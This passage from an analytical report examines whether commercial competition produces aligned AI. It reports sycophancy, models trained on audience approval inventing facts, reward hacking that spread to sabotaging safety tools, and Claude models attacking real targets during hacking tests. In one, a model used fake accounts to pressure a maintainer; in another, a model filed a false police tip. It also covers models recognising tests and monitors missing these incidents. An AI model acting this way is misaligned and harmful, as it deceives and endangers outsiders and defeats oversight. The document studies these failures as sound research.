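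Later reporting suggests that the quick rollback removed only the worst version of a fault that ChatGPT had before the update. The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). It found that the company's leaders were receiving puzzling emails in March, a month before the update, from people who had been having "incredible" conversations with ChatGPT. According to Slashdot's summary, *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone raised concerns about the model, but the company overruled them because A/B tests showed that users kept coming back. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* reports that the Times also identified nearly 50 people who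 had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died.

The two readings describe different stages of the same process, but the second weakens the commercial argument more. The sycophantic model did well in ratings and A/B tests, and OpenAI then withdrew it because of complaints and its own judgement. Neither of OpenAI's accounts mentions a loss of subscribers. Complaints work only when people notice a fault, and this flattery was crude enough that they did. Milder flattery that raised ratings without embarrassing anyone could have passed the same tests and stayed in the model.

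In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. That is a better proxy, since it would reflect the chemistry student's disappointment in June if she were still a customer. But a lonely user who has come to rely on a chatbot's praise might report being satisfied for years.

### Training models to win customers, votes and likes

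El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when a developer trains a model directly on success in a market. They simulated three markets, in which a model wrote sales pitches for electronic goods from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from the biographies of candidates for the US Congress, and social media posts from news articles. Each market had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

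The audience consisted of 20 characters, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Each character read two competing messages, wrote down its thoughts and chose one. El and Zou trained two small models with downloadable weights, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, they kept the message that most of the audience chose, threw the other away, and trained the model to make the winner more likely. In the second method, text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's thoughts. The loss for one item was

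−log π(m\*|a) − Σ log π(tᵢ|a, m₁, m₂)

where π is again the model's probability for a text, a is the product, candidate or article, m₁ and m₂ are the two messages, m\* is the winner, and tᵢ is what character i thought of them.

The table shows the results of text feedback. The gain is how far the trained model's share of choices rose above 50% when it competed against the untrained version. The last two columns give the share of messages in which GPT-4o, as judge, found the fault.

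| Market and model | Gain (percentage points) | Fault | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | Figures not in the source | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | Figures not in the source | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | Figures not in the source | 1.7% | 4.8% |
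| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | Figures not in the source | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In one example, the trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone, though silicone wasn't in the product description. In another, it wrote that a bombing had killed 80 people when the figure in the article was at least 78. The sales gains seen with the simulated audience also appeared with people. When El and Zou showed human participants pairs of product descriptions, the participants chose the trained Llama model's version 520 times out of 925, or 56%.

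The evidence of deception is weaker than the abstract suggests. The abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the gain comes from rejection fine-tuning and the rise from text feedback. The 14.0% is also a relative increase, from 2.28% of pitches to 2.60%. The judge marked the pitches three times and twice found the same rate before and after training. The clearest result is that invented figures nearly tripled in Qwen's social media posts. El and Zou then repeated the experiments with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town. Misrepresentation and populist language again rose on average, but invented figures in campaign statements did not.

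El and Zou instructed the models to keep sales pitches true to the product description, campaign statements true to the biography, and posts true to the facts. But the training rewarded only the audience's choice, so it didn't penalize a model for breaking these instructions if the audience liked the result.

Whether this is a failure of single-single alignment depends on what the seller wanted, as it did with Mark's recommendation system. If the seller meant the instruction about truthfulness, the model is disobeying it, which is a failure of direct alignment. If he included it only for show, the model has learned what he really wanted, and the harm falls on shoppers. Assuming the instructions are sincere, the experiments show a single-single failure, though the seller could reduce it by rewarding accuracy as well as sales.

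He might have good commercial reasons to do so. The simulation ends at the purchase, so nobody returns the watch case, leaves a bad review or sues. El and Zou acknowledge that real users could check claims against other information and penalise invented ones. Their experiments therefore apply most to businesses that depend on first sales or quick reactions, and less to a shop that depends on regular customers.

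### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

A model that can't answer a question correctly can decline to answer or make something up. Hardly any user wants an invented answer presented as fact, so competition ought to remove this fault, especially as an independent firm, Artificial Analysis, measures it and publishes the results. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) covers GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model, released in November. At maximum effort, Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly in the firm's test of factual knowledge. In late October, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, from the same firm, had reported 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon.

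These rates are shares of the questions that a model does not answer correctly. If two models each know the answers to 60 out of 100 questions, the one with a rate of 59% would answer about 24 of the other 40 wrongly and decline 16, while the one with a rate of 4% would answer one or two wrongly and decline the rest. Astra did answer more of the questions correctly than any other model except Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

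The gap could reflect a trade-off that buyers accept. A programmer may not mind guesses if running the code exposes them, while a lawyer looking up precedents would mind very much. But a model doesn't have to be weak to guess rarely, since Gemini 4 Carbon scored 60 on the firm's overall index, only slightly behind Astra. Buyers who look only at overall scores will barely see the difference. When Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the index in October, it gave 5% of the weight to avoiding guesses, so cutting the guessing rate from 59% to 4% would add less than three points out of 100, other things being equal.

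OpenAI has reasons to reduce guessing and has made some progress. LeMagIT's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported in September that the previous Astra model hallucinated significantly less. In its October Model Spec, OpenAI asks models to be truthful about their uncertainty. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI released a model that guessed more often than not when it didn't know the answer. The company presumably released it because it expected customers to value the model's other abilities enough to use it anyway.

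Users had a broader complaint about the same model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, wrote that the model could solve extremely hard problems but struggled to work out what the user wanted, and that most of the feedback was negative. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the company had more work to do on making its models "nice to work with" and said upcoming releases would prioritise this. As with GPT-4o, dissatisfied users got the company's attention after the release. But a model can be nice to work with and still not quite do what the user intends, as GPT-4o's flattery showed.

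### Can biased competitors add up to an honest market?

The best counterargument is that competition can give users what they want even if every provider's model is somewhat misaligned. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) proves that it can, provided that the providers' biases differ in the right way.

They describe what each party wants by a utility function, which gives a number to every combination of an action and a state of the world. The user has utility u, and provider i has utility Uᵢ. The condition is that some weighted mixture of the providers' utilities comes close to the user's:

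|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every action a and state y. The weights w cannot be negative and add up to at most 1, c is a constant, and ε is the largest error. Mathematicians call the set of all weighted averages of some points their convex hull. For pins on a map, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. The user's utility has to lie inside the band or near it, even if it is far from every pin.

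Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults AI models with ties to drug companies. The numbers below are invented. Drug A suits half of her patients better and drug B the other half, but she can't tell which drug suits which patient. The maker of A sponsors AI provider 1, and the maker of B sponsors AI provider 2.

| Patient and drug | Doctor | Provider 1 | Provider 2 | Average of the providers |
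|---|---|---|---|---|
| First type, drug A | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| First type, drug B | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Second type, drug A | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Second type, drug B | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

Provider 1 prefers drug A for every patient and provider 2 prefers drug B, so neither is aligned with the doctor. But their biases cancel, so the average of their utilities exactly matches the doctor's.

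Suppose each model always recommends its sponsor's drug. The doctor learns nothing and, out of habit, prescribes A to everyone. On average she gets 0.55, provider 1 gets 0.85 and provider 2 gets 0.25. Provider 2 can do better by offering a model that recommends the drug that suits each patient. If she follows its recommendations, all three get 0.65. The same reasoning applies whenever the condition holds exactly. If the user is doing worse than she could, the mixture of the providers' utilities is also lower than it could be, so at least one provider would gain from giving her the best result.

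The theorems concern Nash equilibria, in which no provider could do better by changing its own model alone. In the first theorem, the user talks to all the models before acting. If a perfectly aligned model could have shown her the best action, she does as well in every equilibrium as she would have with that model. In the second, the user reports her views honestly and sometimes makes mistakes, but she still does nearly as well under a somewhat weaker assumption about what she could learn. In the third, which is closest to ordinary buying, the user tests all the models, works out how well she would do with each, and uses only the best. In equilibrium she gets nearly what a perfectly aligned model would give her, without further assumptions about the information she and the models have.

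Collina and colleagues also tested the condition on data. They had a language model judge 1,000 ethical scenarios under one prompt, standing in for the human, and under 100 rewordings of it, standing in for imperfectly aligned AIs. The best mixture of the AIs' judgements was much closer to the human's than any single AI's was. They found the same with film ratings and with people's answers to opinion polls. A mixture can always do at least as well as its best component on the data used to choose it, so only the size of the improvement is informative. Rewordings of one prompt are also an easier test than real companies' AIs would be, because nothing pushes the rewordings' errors in the same direction.

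The condition fails when all the providers share a bias. The example could also include a cheap generic drug that the doctor values at 0.8 for every patient. Each provider would value it at only 0.3, because neither sponsor makes it. For the first type of patient, each provider values the two branded drugs at 0.6 on average, so any mixture of the providers' utilities ranks at least one branded drug above the generic, while the doctor ranks the generic first. Neither provider gains by telling her about the generic, and adding a third provider whose sponsor also sells a branded drug would not help.

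Guessing looks more like the original example, because providers differ in how often their models guess, and a buyer who cares can choose a model that rarely does. Flattery looks more like the generic drug. Chatbot companies generally benefit when people keep their subscriptions, and many train on human ratings that tend to favour agreement. If every provider's model errs towards pleasing the user, having more providers will not cancel out the errors.

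The third theorem also depends on the user testing the models against what she really wants. In October, the chemistry student would probably try several chatbots on that evening's homework. Competition would then give her the one that did the homework best.

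## Whether buyers and developers can tell that a system is aligned

The second premise of the commercial argument is that buyers or developers can tell whether a system does what its principal intends. This is much more likely to hold for some kinds of conduct than for others. The chemistry student will learn from her exam result in June whether her chatbot helped, but many buyers of AI never get a comparable test.

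Economists sort a product's qualities by when a buyer can check them. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished search qualities, which a buyer can check before paying, from experience qualities, which she discovers by using the product. The colour of a coat is a search quality and the taste of tinned tuna is an experience quality. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence qualities, which a buyer cannot judge even after using the product. An appendix operation is a credence good, because a patient who recovers well may never learn whether his appendix needed to come out.

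An AI agent has qualities of all three kinds. A customer can find its price on the developer's website and learn within days whether it follows instructions. But she will probably never learn whether it would break into a stranger's computers if that were the only way to finish a job.

### When buyers cannot see quality

George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) explains what can happen to a market when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. If buyers can't tell good used cars from bad ones ("lemons" in American slang), they will pay only what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars then keep them, so the average car for sale gets worse and buyers offer even less.

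Suppose half of the AI agents on sale are careful and half are careless. A careful one is worth $1,000 a month to a customer and costs its developer $800 to provide. A careless one is worth $400 and costs $300. If customers could tell them apart, the careful agent would sell for between $800 and $1,000, and both sides would gain. But customers who can't tell will pay at most $700, the average of $1,000 and $400. At that price, developers of careful agents would lose at least $100 a month on every customer, so they would leave the market. Once customers realize that only careless agents remain, they will pay no more than $400.

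Making care cheaper does not necessarily keep the better product on the market. If a careful agent cost $600 a month per customer, its developer could stay in business at a price of $700 and earn $100. But since no customer would notice if the developer dropped the care, it could cut its costs to $300 and earn $400 instead.

The market for AI will not collapse like this, because customers can see most of what they are paying for. They can compare how well two agents write code and how often each ignores an instruction, and they will pay more for the better one. But the example implies that they will pay nothing extra for the part they can't see, so a developer may spend too little on that part while competing fiercely on everything else.

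Markets have ways of dealing with hidden quality, several of which Akerlof discussed. A seller can offer a guarantee, build a brand it has good reason to protect, or submit to inspection by someone the buyer trusts. A guarantee or a brand works only if people eventually discover faults and can trace them to the product. Inspection can work earlier, but only if the inspector can find the fault.

### Ordinary obedience and rare conduct

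Everyday obedience is an experience good, meaning that buyers can judge it once they use the product. If an assistant keeps ignoring a request for short answers, its user will notice within a week. Users have a harder time noticing when an assistant is guessing, but Artificial Analysis can measure this by asking questions with known answers.

If a firm gives an agent 1,000 tasks a year and the agent does something seriously wrong in one task out of 100,000, the firm has about a 1% chance of encountering the fault in a given year. If a competing agent never does this but formats its reports slightly worse, a firm judging by its own experience will almost certainly prefer the more dangerous product.

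The developer has a much better chance of detecting the fault than any one customer. If it has 10,000 customers like this one, they give its agents 10 million tasks a year, and the fault occurs about 100 times. This is the main reply to the lemons argument about AI, and it is a strong one, because the second premise requires only that buyers or developers can tell whether a system is aligned. But the developer has to recognise those 100 cases among 10 million, in records that some customers may not want it to read. An agent may also overstep its instructions without saying so and report that it finished the job. The customer would then see a success, and an automatic count of completed tasks would include it.

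Competition can reward developers for making a model look aligned, and this affects what they focus on. A reviewer can ask a new model about hacking and judge its answer in a minute, but judging how it will behave twenty hours into a difficult task takes much longer. A developer that improves the model's answers will therefore get credit sooner than one that improves its conduct.

### Safety training that worked in conversation

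An experiment at Anthropic shows how a system can seem aligned without being aligned, even when no one intends it. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues published it in November 2025 as *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, partly by training it on documents that described them. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on real coding tasks from the development of Claude, Anthropic's family of models, choosing tasks on which they knew cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, as they expected.

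The model also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded, including hiding its intentions, cooperating with malicious actors and sabotaging safety tools (IBTimes UK, *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*). When MacDiarmid and colleagues had it work on the code of a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of runs. They argue that training had linked cheating with misbehaviour in general, so learning to cheat made the model more inclined to misbehave in other ways.

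The researchers then tried to correct the model using RLHF with ordinary chat-style requests. Afterwards, the model behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved in agentic tasks, in which a model takes a series of actions with software tools. A customer or developer who tested it only in conversation would have concluded that the training had worked.

MacDiarmid and colleagues did find the remaining fault, along with three remedies that worked. Developers can prevent the cheating, make safety training more varied, or tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable in that setting. With the third remedy, the model still cheated on the tasks but didn't behave worse elsewhere. These results support the view that developers can detect faults that their customers can't. But the researchers had planted the information about cheating and knew roughly what to look for, whereas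 a developer checking a new product doesn't know whether it has a fault or what that fault might be.

### The July 2026 incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found such a fault by accident. In July 2026 it was testing how well several models could solve a hacking exercise in which an agent has to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, and the models ran without their usual safeguards against hacking. AISI found that in 10 of 122 runs an agent had acted against real people or organisations outside the exercise. It counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Claude Mythos 5, a model Anthropic had released the month before. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

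In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). This was a failure of direct alignment, since AISI wanted the model to attack only a simulated network.

Mythos 5 had written in its reasoning that the maintainer was a simulated character. If that was an honest mistake, clearer information should have stopped the model from attacking. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, using a simulation with no internet access. During long tasks, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, added up to 16 pieces of information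 indicating that the maintainer was a real person who had nothing to do with the exercise, and let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Separately, they asked it whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was allowed.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of bounds, but its behaviour did not change. With all 16 additions, it continued the attack, or preparations for it, in all 25 runs. It usually stopped only when the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, and even then it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

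Six of the seven models in this comparison, including two from OpenAI, often continued the attack in situations where they said it would cause harm. The size of the gap between what the models said and what they did depends on how the question is worded. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear mismatch in just three models, all from Anthropic.

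Anyone buying or approving an AI system might simply ask it about the rules, but here the correct answers would have led them to the wrong conclusion about its behavior. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, though they lacked the details of Anthropic's training needed to check this. MacDiarmid and colleagues had earlier found a similar gap between their model's answers and its actions after chat-style safety training.

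### Equal scores with different causes

Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises, several times each, to find out whether the incident was a fluke. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main reason it gave in its reasoning when it did not.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not going ahead |
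|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
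| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same perfect score, but their written reasoning shows different reasons for not attacking. Opus 5.5 mostly judged an attack to be wrong or outside its task, while GPT-5.5 mostly expected it to be difficult. A more capable model with GPT-5.5's inclinations might well have attacked. A buyer who saw only the scores could not know this, and even the researchers had to rely on the written reasoning, which may not reflect what produced the behaviour.

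A clean score is also weak evidence about very rare misbehaviour. If a model misbehaves in a fraction p of runs, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 300, that is about 5%. So Opus 5.5's 300 clean runs are good evidence that it misbehaves in fewer than about one in a hundred exercises of this kind, but they are too few to distinguish a rate of one in a thousand from zero.

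Some of the other figures may also be unreliable. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it might act differently on the real internet. Opus 4.8 ran out of room for its reasoning in about three quarters of its runs, and might have attacked more often with more room.

### What Anthropic could see, and when

Unlike its customers, Anthropic can read a model's full reasoning, rerun an incident from any point with altered evidence, and examine the model's internal activity. It did all three for an assessment, published in September 2026, of four earlier incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a faulty set-up had left them connected.

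With these methods, Anthropic found evidence that no ordinary customer could have discovered, and it corrected its first explanation. In July it had said that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated, which made the incidents look more like mistakes in running the tests. By September it had concluded that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it continue. Other copies of the model, shown the same evidence without the history of the task, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Mythos 5 also admitted possible harm more readily when the researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers.

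According to the same assessment, Anthropic's audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of test runs and found three of the four incidents, but it overlooked a group of records containing the fourth, which dated from January and came to light in August. A wider search of roughly 481 million records found nothing else as serious, so the company can search very thoroughly once it knows what to look for.

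Anthropic got mixed results when it later tested automatic monitors on the incidents. Its new live monitors, which can block an action as the model attempts it, reliably caught this kind of behaviour. A different monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation. This weakness matters for the second premise because a developer with millions of records has to rely on machines to read most of them. Monitors based on interpretability may eventually help, since they don't depend on what a model writes, but Anthropic doesn't yet trust them as a main defence.

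Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack and the usual safeguards are on. That is reasonable for hacking, but the company's October disclosures also included a case that involved no hacking.

On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, a model it sells to businesses, invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page had a police form for tips about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. The model submitted the form, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, though the page contained no description. The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had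 told the model not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

In Korinek and Balwit's terms, part of the failure lay in conveying the goal, since careless instructions left a gap. Still, no one at Anthropic wanted a false witness statement, and a sensible assistant would have known that. More important for the second premise, the tip went unnoticed for 72 days. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) dates the discovery to 28 September, when Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs. Philadelphia's police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

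The tip was one of several unintended actions on real websites that Anthropic disclosed on 9 October. In other cases, Claude models exploited software flaws on outside servers and worked around restrictions to get paid data. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal. It also switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. That was a substantial restriction, and it suggests the company was not confident it had been seeing everything. A business that sends an agent to thousands of web pages is even less likely than Anthropic to read the logs.

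### Better behaved, or better at spotting tests

The most encouraging evidence for the commercial argument is that Anthropic's newer models did much better. In AISI's 100 exercises, the rate fell from 60% for Mythos 5 to 1% or less for the three Claude models released after it. The improvement was smaller in Anthropic's own simulation of a badly configured exercise, where Mythos 5 did something severely harmful about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30%. One could read this as the market's usual cycle, in which a known fault embarrasses the seller, who mostly fixes it in the next version.

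But the newer models were also more likely to suspect that somebody was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of its runs, but when Järviniemi and colleagues asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it named alignment testing 45% of the time. The later Claude models suspected a test far more often, and in the replay of the July incident, models that suspected one generally refrained from attacking. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore say they can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment.

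Anthropic favours a more hopeful explanation, that changes to its training produced the improvement. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the two organisations as disagreeing. Anthropic has some direct evidence for its view, since adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning on a test that it had kept out of training. Some of the improvement is therefore probably real, but it's unclear how much, because a model might recognise the new test as well.

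Passing a test is weaker evidence of alignment if a misaligned model can recognise tests. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that its new model is misaligned. A misaligned model would attack in 60% of tests like these if it believed they were real, and an aligned model would never attack. If the misaligned model can't recognise tests, it has a 40% chance of passing a single one, and a pass lowers the probability of misalignment from 50% to about 29%. If it recognises 90% of tests and behaves well in those, it has a 94% chance of passing, and a pass lowers the probability only to about 48%.

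More tests help a great deal if the model has to recognise each one separately, because it will eventually miss some. A hundred passes would then lower the probability to about 0.2%. But if the model can recognise every test by a feature they all share, the developer learns nothing from the hundred passes, and the probability stays at 50%. A shared feature of this kind is a real possibility in AISI's exercises, which all ran in simulators built with the same tool.

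A model can behave this way without plotting, just as a schoolchild can behave well in front of an inspector without planning what to do when he leaves. The usual commercial response may make the problem worse. Anthropic has sensibly added tests for these behaviours to its pre-release checks, but each time a developer changes its training in response to such tests, the next model's good scores become a little less informative about situations unlike the tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes among the limitations of its assessment.

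### Outside inspectors

If buyers can't judge a product and don't entirely trust the seller, an independent inspector can help, as surveyors do for people buying houses. Something like this now exists for AI. In early 2026 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, ran a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents working inside AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and METR published the results in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. AISI also publishes its findings, including unflattering ones. Anthropic cooperated with AISI's study of the July incident and let some AISI researchers read complete records.

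The most relevant inspection for the second premise is METR's review of a risk report by Anthropic. The company claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with this claim as their best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

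Their review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. Anthropic had no obligation to let critics publish, so it was more open than the lemons model would predict. But the reviewers concluded that neither they nor Anthropic could confidently rule out misalignment.

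METR's earlier *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, partly because weeks of public use had passed without a major incident. This is useful evidence about how a model already on sale behaves, but it comes too late to help decide whether to release the model. A model that behaves badly only in rare circumstances can also go for weeks without encountering them.

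Inspecting an AI developer, unlike surveying a house, can also expose information that helps competitors. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate concern for any business, and perhaps for public safety too. But a competitive company may have the most reason to withhold the evidence that outsiders most need to check an assessor's conclusions.

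Companies can also decide whether to have an inspection at all. In September, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reported that Anthropic had released the model without sending it to AISI first, the first time it had bypassed the institute. This was about a month after AISI published its report on Mythos 5's conduct. Mythos 5.1 did well in AISI's October study, but customers had been using it for weeks by then.

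Anthropic has since given inspectors better terms for at least one investigation. Its agreement with METR on the four earlier hacking incidents runs for an initial eight weeks. METR can read records from outside the period of the incidents and question employees, who are allowed to share confidential information. Such access removes one obstacle to judging a model from outside. The other obstacle remains, since nobody yet has a test that reliably predicts how a model will behave when it doesn't think it is being tested.

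## How reliable a system must be before a company releases it

Even a developer that could measure reliability perfectly would have to decide how much is enough. The third premise of the commercial argument is that developers will hold a system back until it is good enough, even under competition. How a company makes this decision also affects what alignment research achieves, because the same advance can make a product more reliable or just let the company release it sooner.

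### A fixed threshold or a trade-off

Critch and Christiano argued about this in the comments on Critch's November 2020 post. Critch thinks a company releases a technology once it reaches a certain level of reliability, so robustness research leads to an earlier release of a product about as reliable as it would have been anyway. He took the same view of alignment research and saw the earlier release as a drawback, since it leaves governments less time to agree on treaties about powerful AI. In June 2024, he wrote in *Safety isn't safety without a social model* that advances in safety and alignment "almost always shorten AI timelines", meaning the time until much more capable AI arrives. He argued that companies use such advances almost immediately to ship products faster.

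Christiano found it more plausible that companies weigh several qualities together. A company might release a system when its reliability and speed add up to some total. If research then improves reliability, the company can release a more reliable but slower product than it would otherwise have sold.

Suppose a system's reliability R starts at 50 and rises by 10 points a year, while its speed S starts at 40 and rises by 5. Suppose also that a company following Critch's model releases the system when R reaches 70, and one following Christiano's model releases it when R + S reaches 120. The table shows what happens if a research result adds 15 points to R at the start.

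| Release rule | Without the research | With the research |
|---|---|---|
| R reaches 70 | 2 years, R = 70, S = 50 | 6 months, R = 70, S = 42.5 |
| R + S reaches 120 | 2 years, R = 70, S = 50 | 1 year, R = 75, S = 45 |

Even under Christiano's rule, customers get only 5 of the 15 points as extra reliability, because the company uses the rest to release a year earlier. More generally, if reliability (R) rises by r points a year and the other qualities (S) by s, research that adds b points to R raises reliability at release by b × s/(r + s). The faster the other qualities improve on their own, the more of those b points customers get as reliability. If the other qualities don't improve at all, the two rules give the same result.

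Christiano and Critch returned to the subject in 2021, after Critch published a story about automated companies that slowly escape human control. In the story, people adopt less well aligned systems because they are more capable, and eventually even the owners are worse off. Christiano thought this trade-off contradicted Critch's earlier position that reliability matters so much in such decisions that one could roughly treat it as the only factor.

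Critch replied that he meant a minimum that a system has to meet, not a quality that companies try to maximise. He expected that companies would, by default, want a system reliable enough to maintain or increase its stakeholders' competitive advantage, without asking whether it was reliable enough for a world economy that keeps humanity alive.

This answers part of the charge, because a company that sets a minimum for reliability can still favor capability over further reliability once it meets that minimum. But how reliable a product must be to give its owner an advantage depends on its other capabilities and its cost, so the threshold changes with them. This makes it similar to Christiano's rule. They left the matter unsettled, partly because, as Critch noted, companies keep much of the relevant information confidential.

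A company could also apply both rules. If it requires R to be at least 80 as well as a total of 120, the minimum decides the release date. The research brings release forward from three years to 18 months, and R at release is 80 with or without it. If the minimum is only 60, the total decides the date, and the research raises R at release from 70 to 75. Critch's view therefore fits products whose buyers will not accept failures at any price, and Christiano's fits those whose buyers will accept some mistakes in return for more capability.

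OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 before RLHF had made the model more reliable, but it offered ChatGPT to the general public only afterwards.

### What two years of releases show

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents had become more reliable as they became more capable. The researchers compared 15 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general tasks, such as finding information on the web, and 26 simulated customer-service tasks for an airline. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, made some software tools fail, and asked the agents how confident they were.

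One of their measures, consistency, is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts at a task in which an agent succeeds. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that succeeds in four attempts out of five scores only 0.36, because its user can't tell which attempt will fail.

Accuracy rose a great deal over the two years, but overall reliability improved only slightly. It improved moderately in customer service and hardly at all on the general tasks. Agents that could do a task often failed when they repeated it, and many still did worse when a request was reworded. All three companies' models had similar reliability. However, the newest models broke rules much less often, such as the one against changing a booking without authorisation, and their stated confidence was a better guide to how often they were right.

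Critch's rule would produce roughly this pattern if companies turned to capability once reliability was acceptable. Christiano's would too, if buyers wanted the new capabilities enough to accept almost unchanged reliability. The results therefore don't show which rule is right, but they are evidence against the hope that competition steadily improves every kind of reliability. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that developers deliberately trained for the parts that improved. Their tests covered only two kinds of work and did not measure alignment itself, since an agent can consistently pursue a goal its user never intended.

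They also argue that the reliability an agent needs depends on how much it does without supervision. Programmers took up coding assistants early, despite the mistakes, because they could check the code before using it. An agent that succeeds at 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when nobody checks its work.

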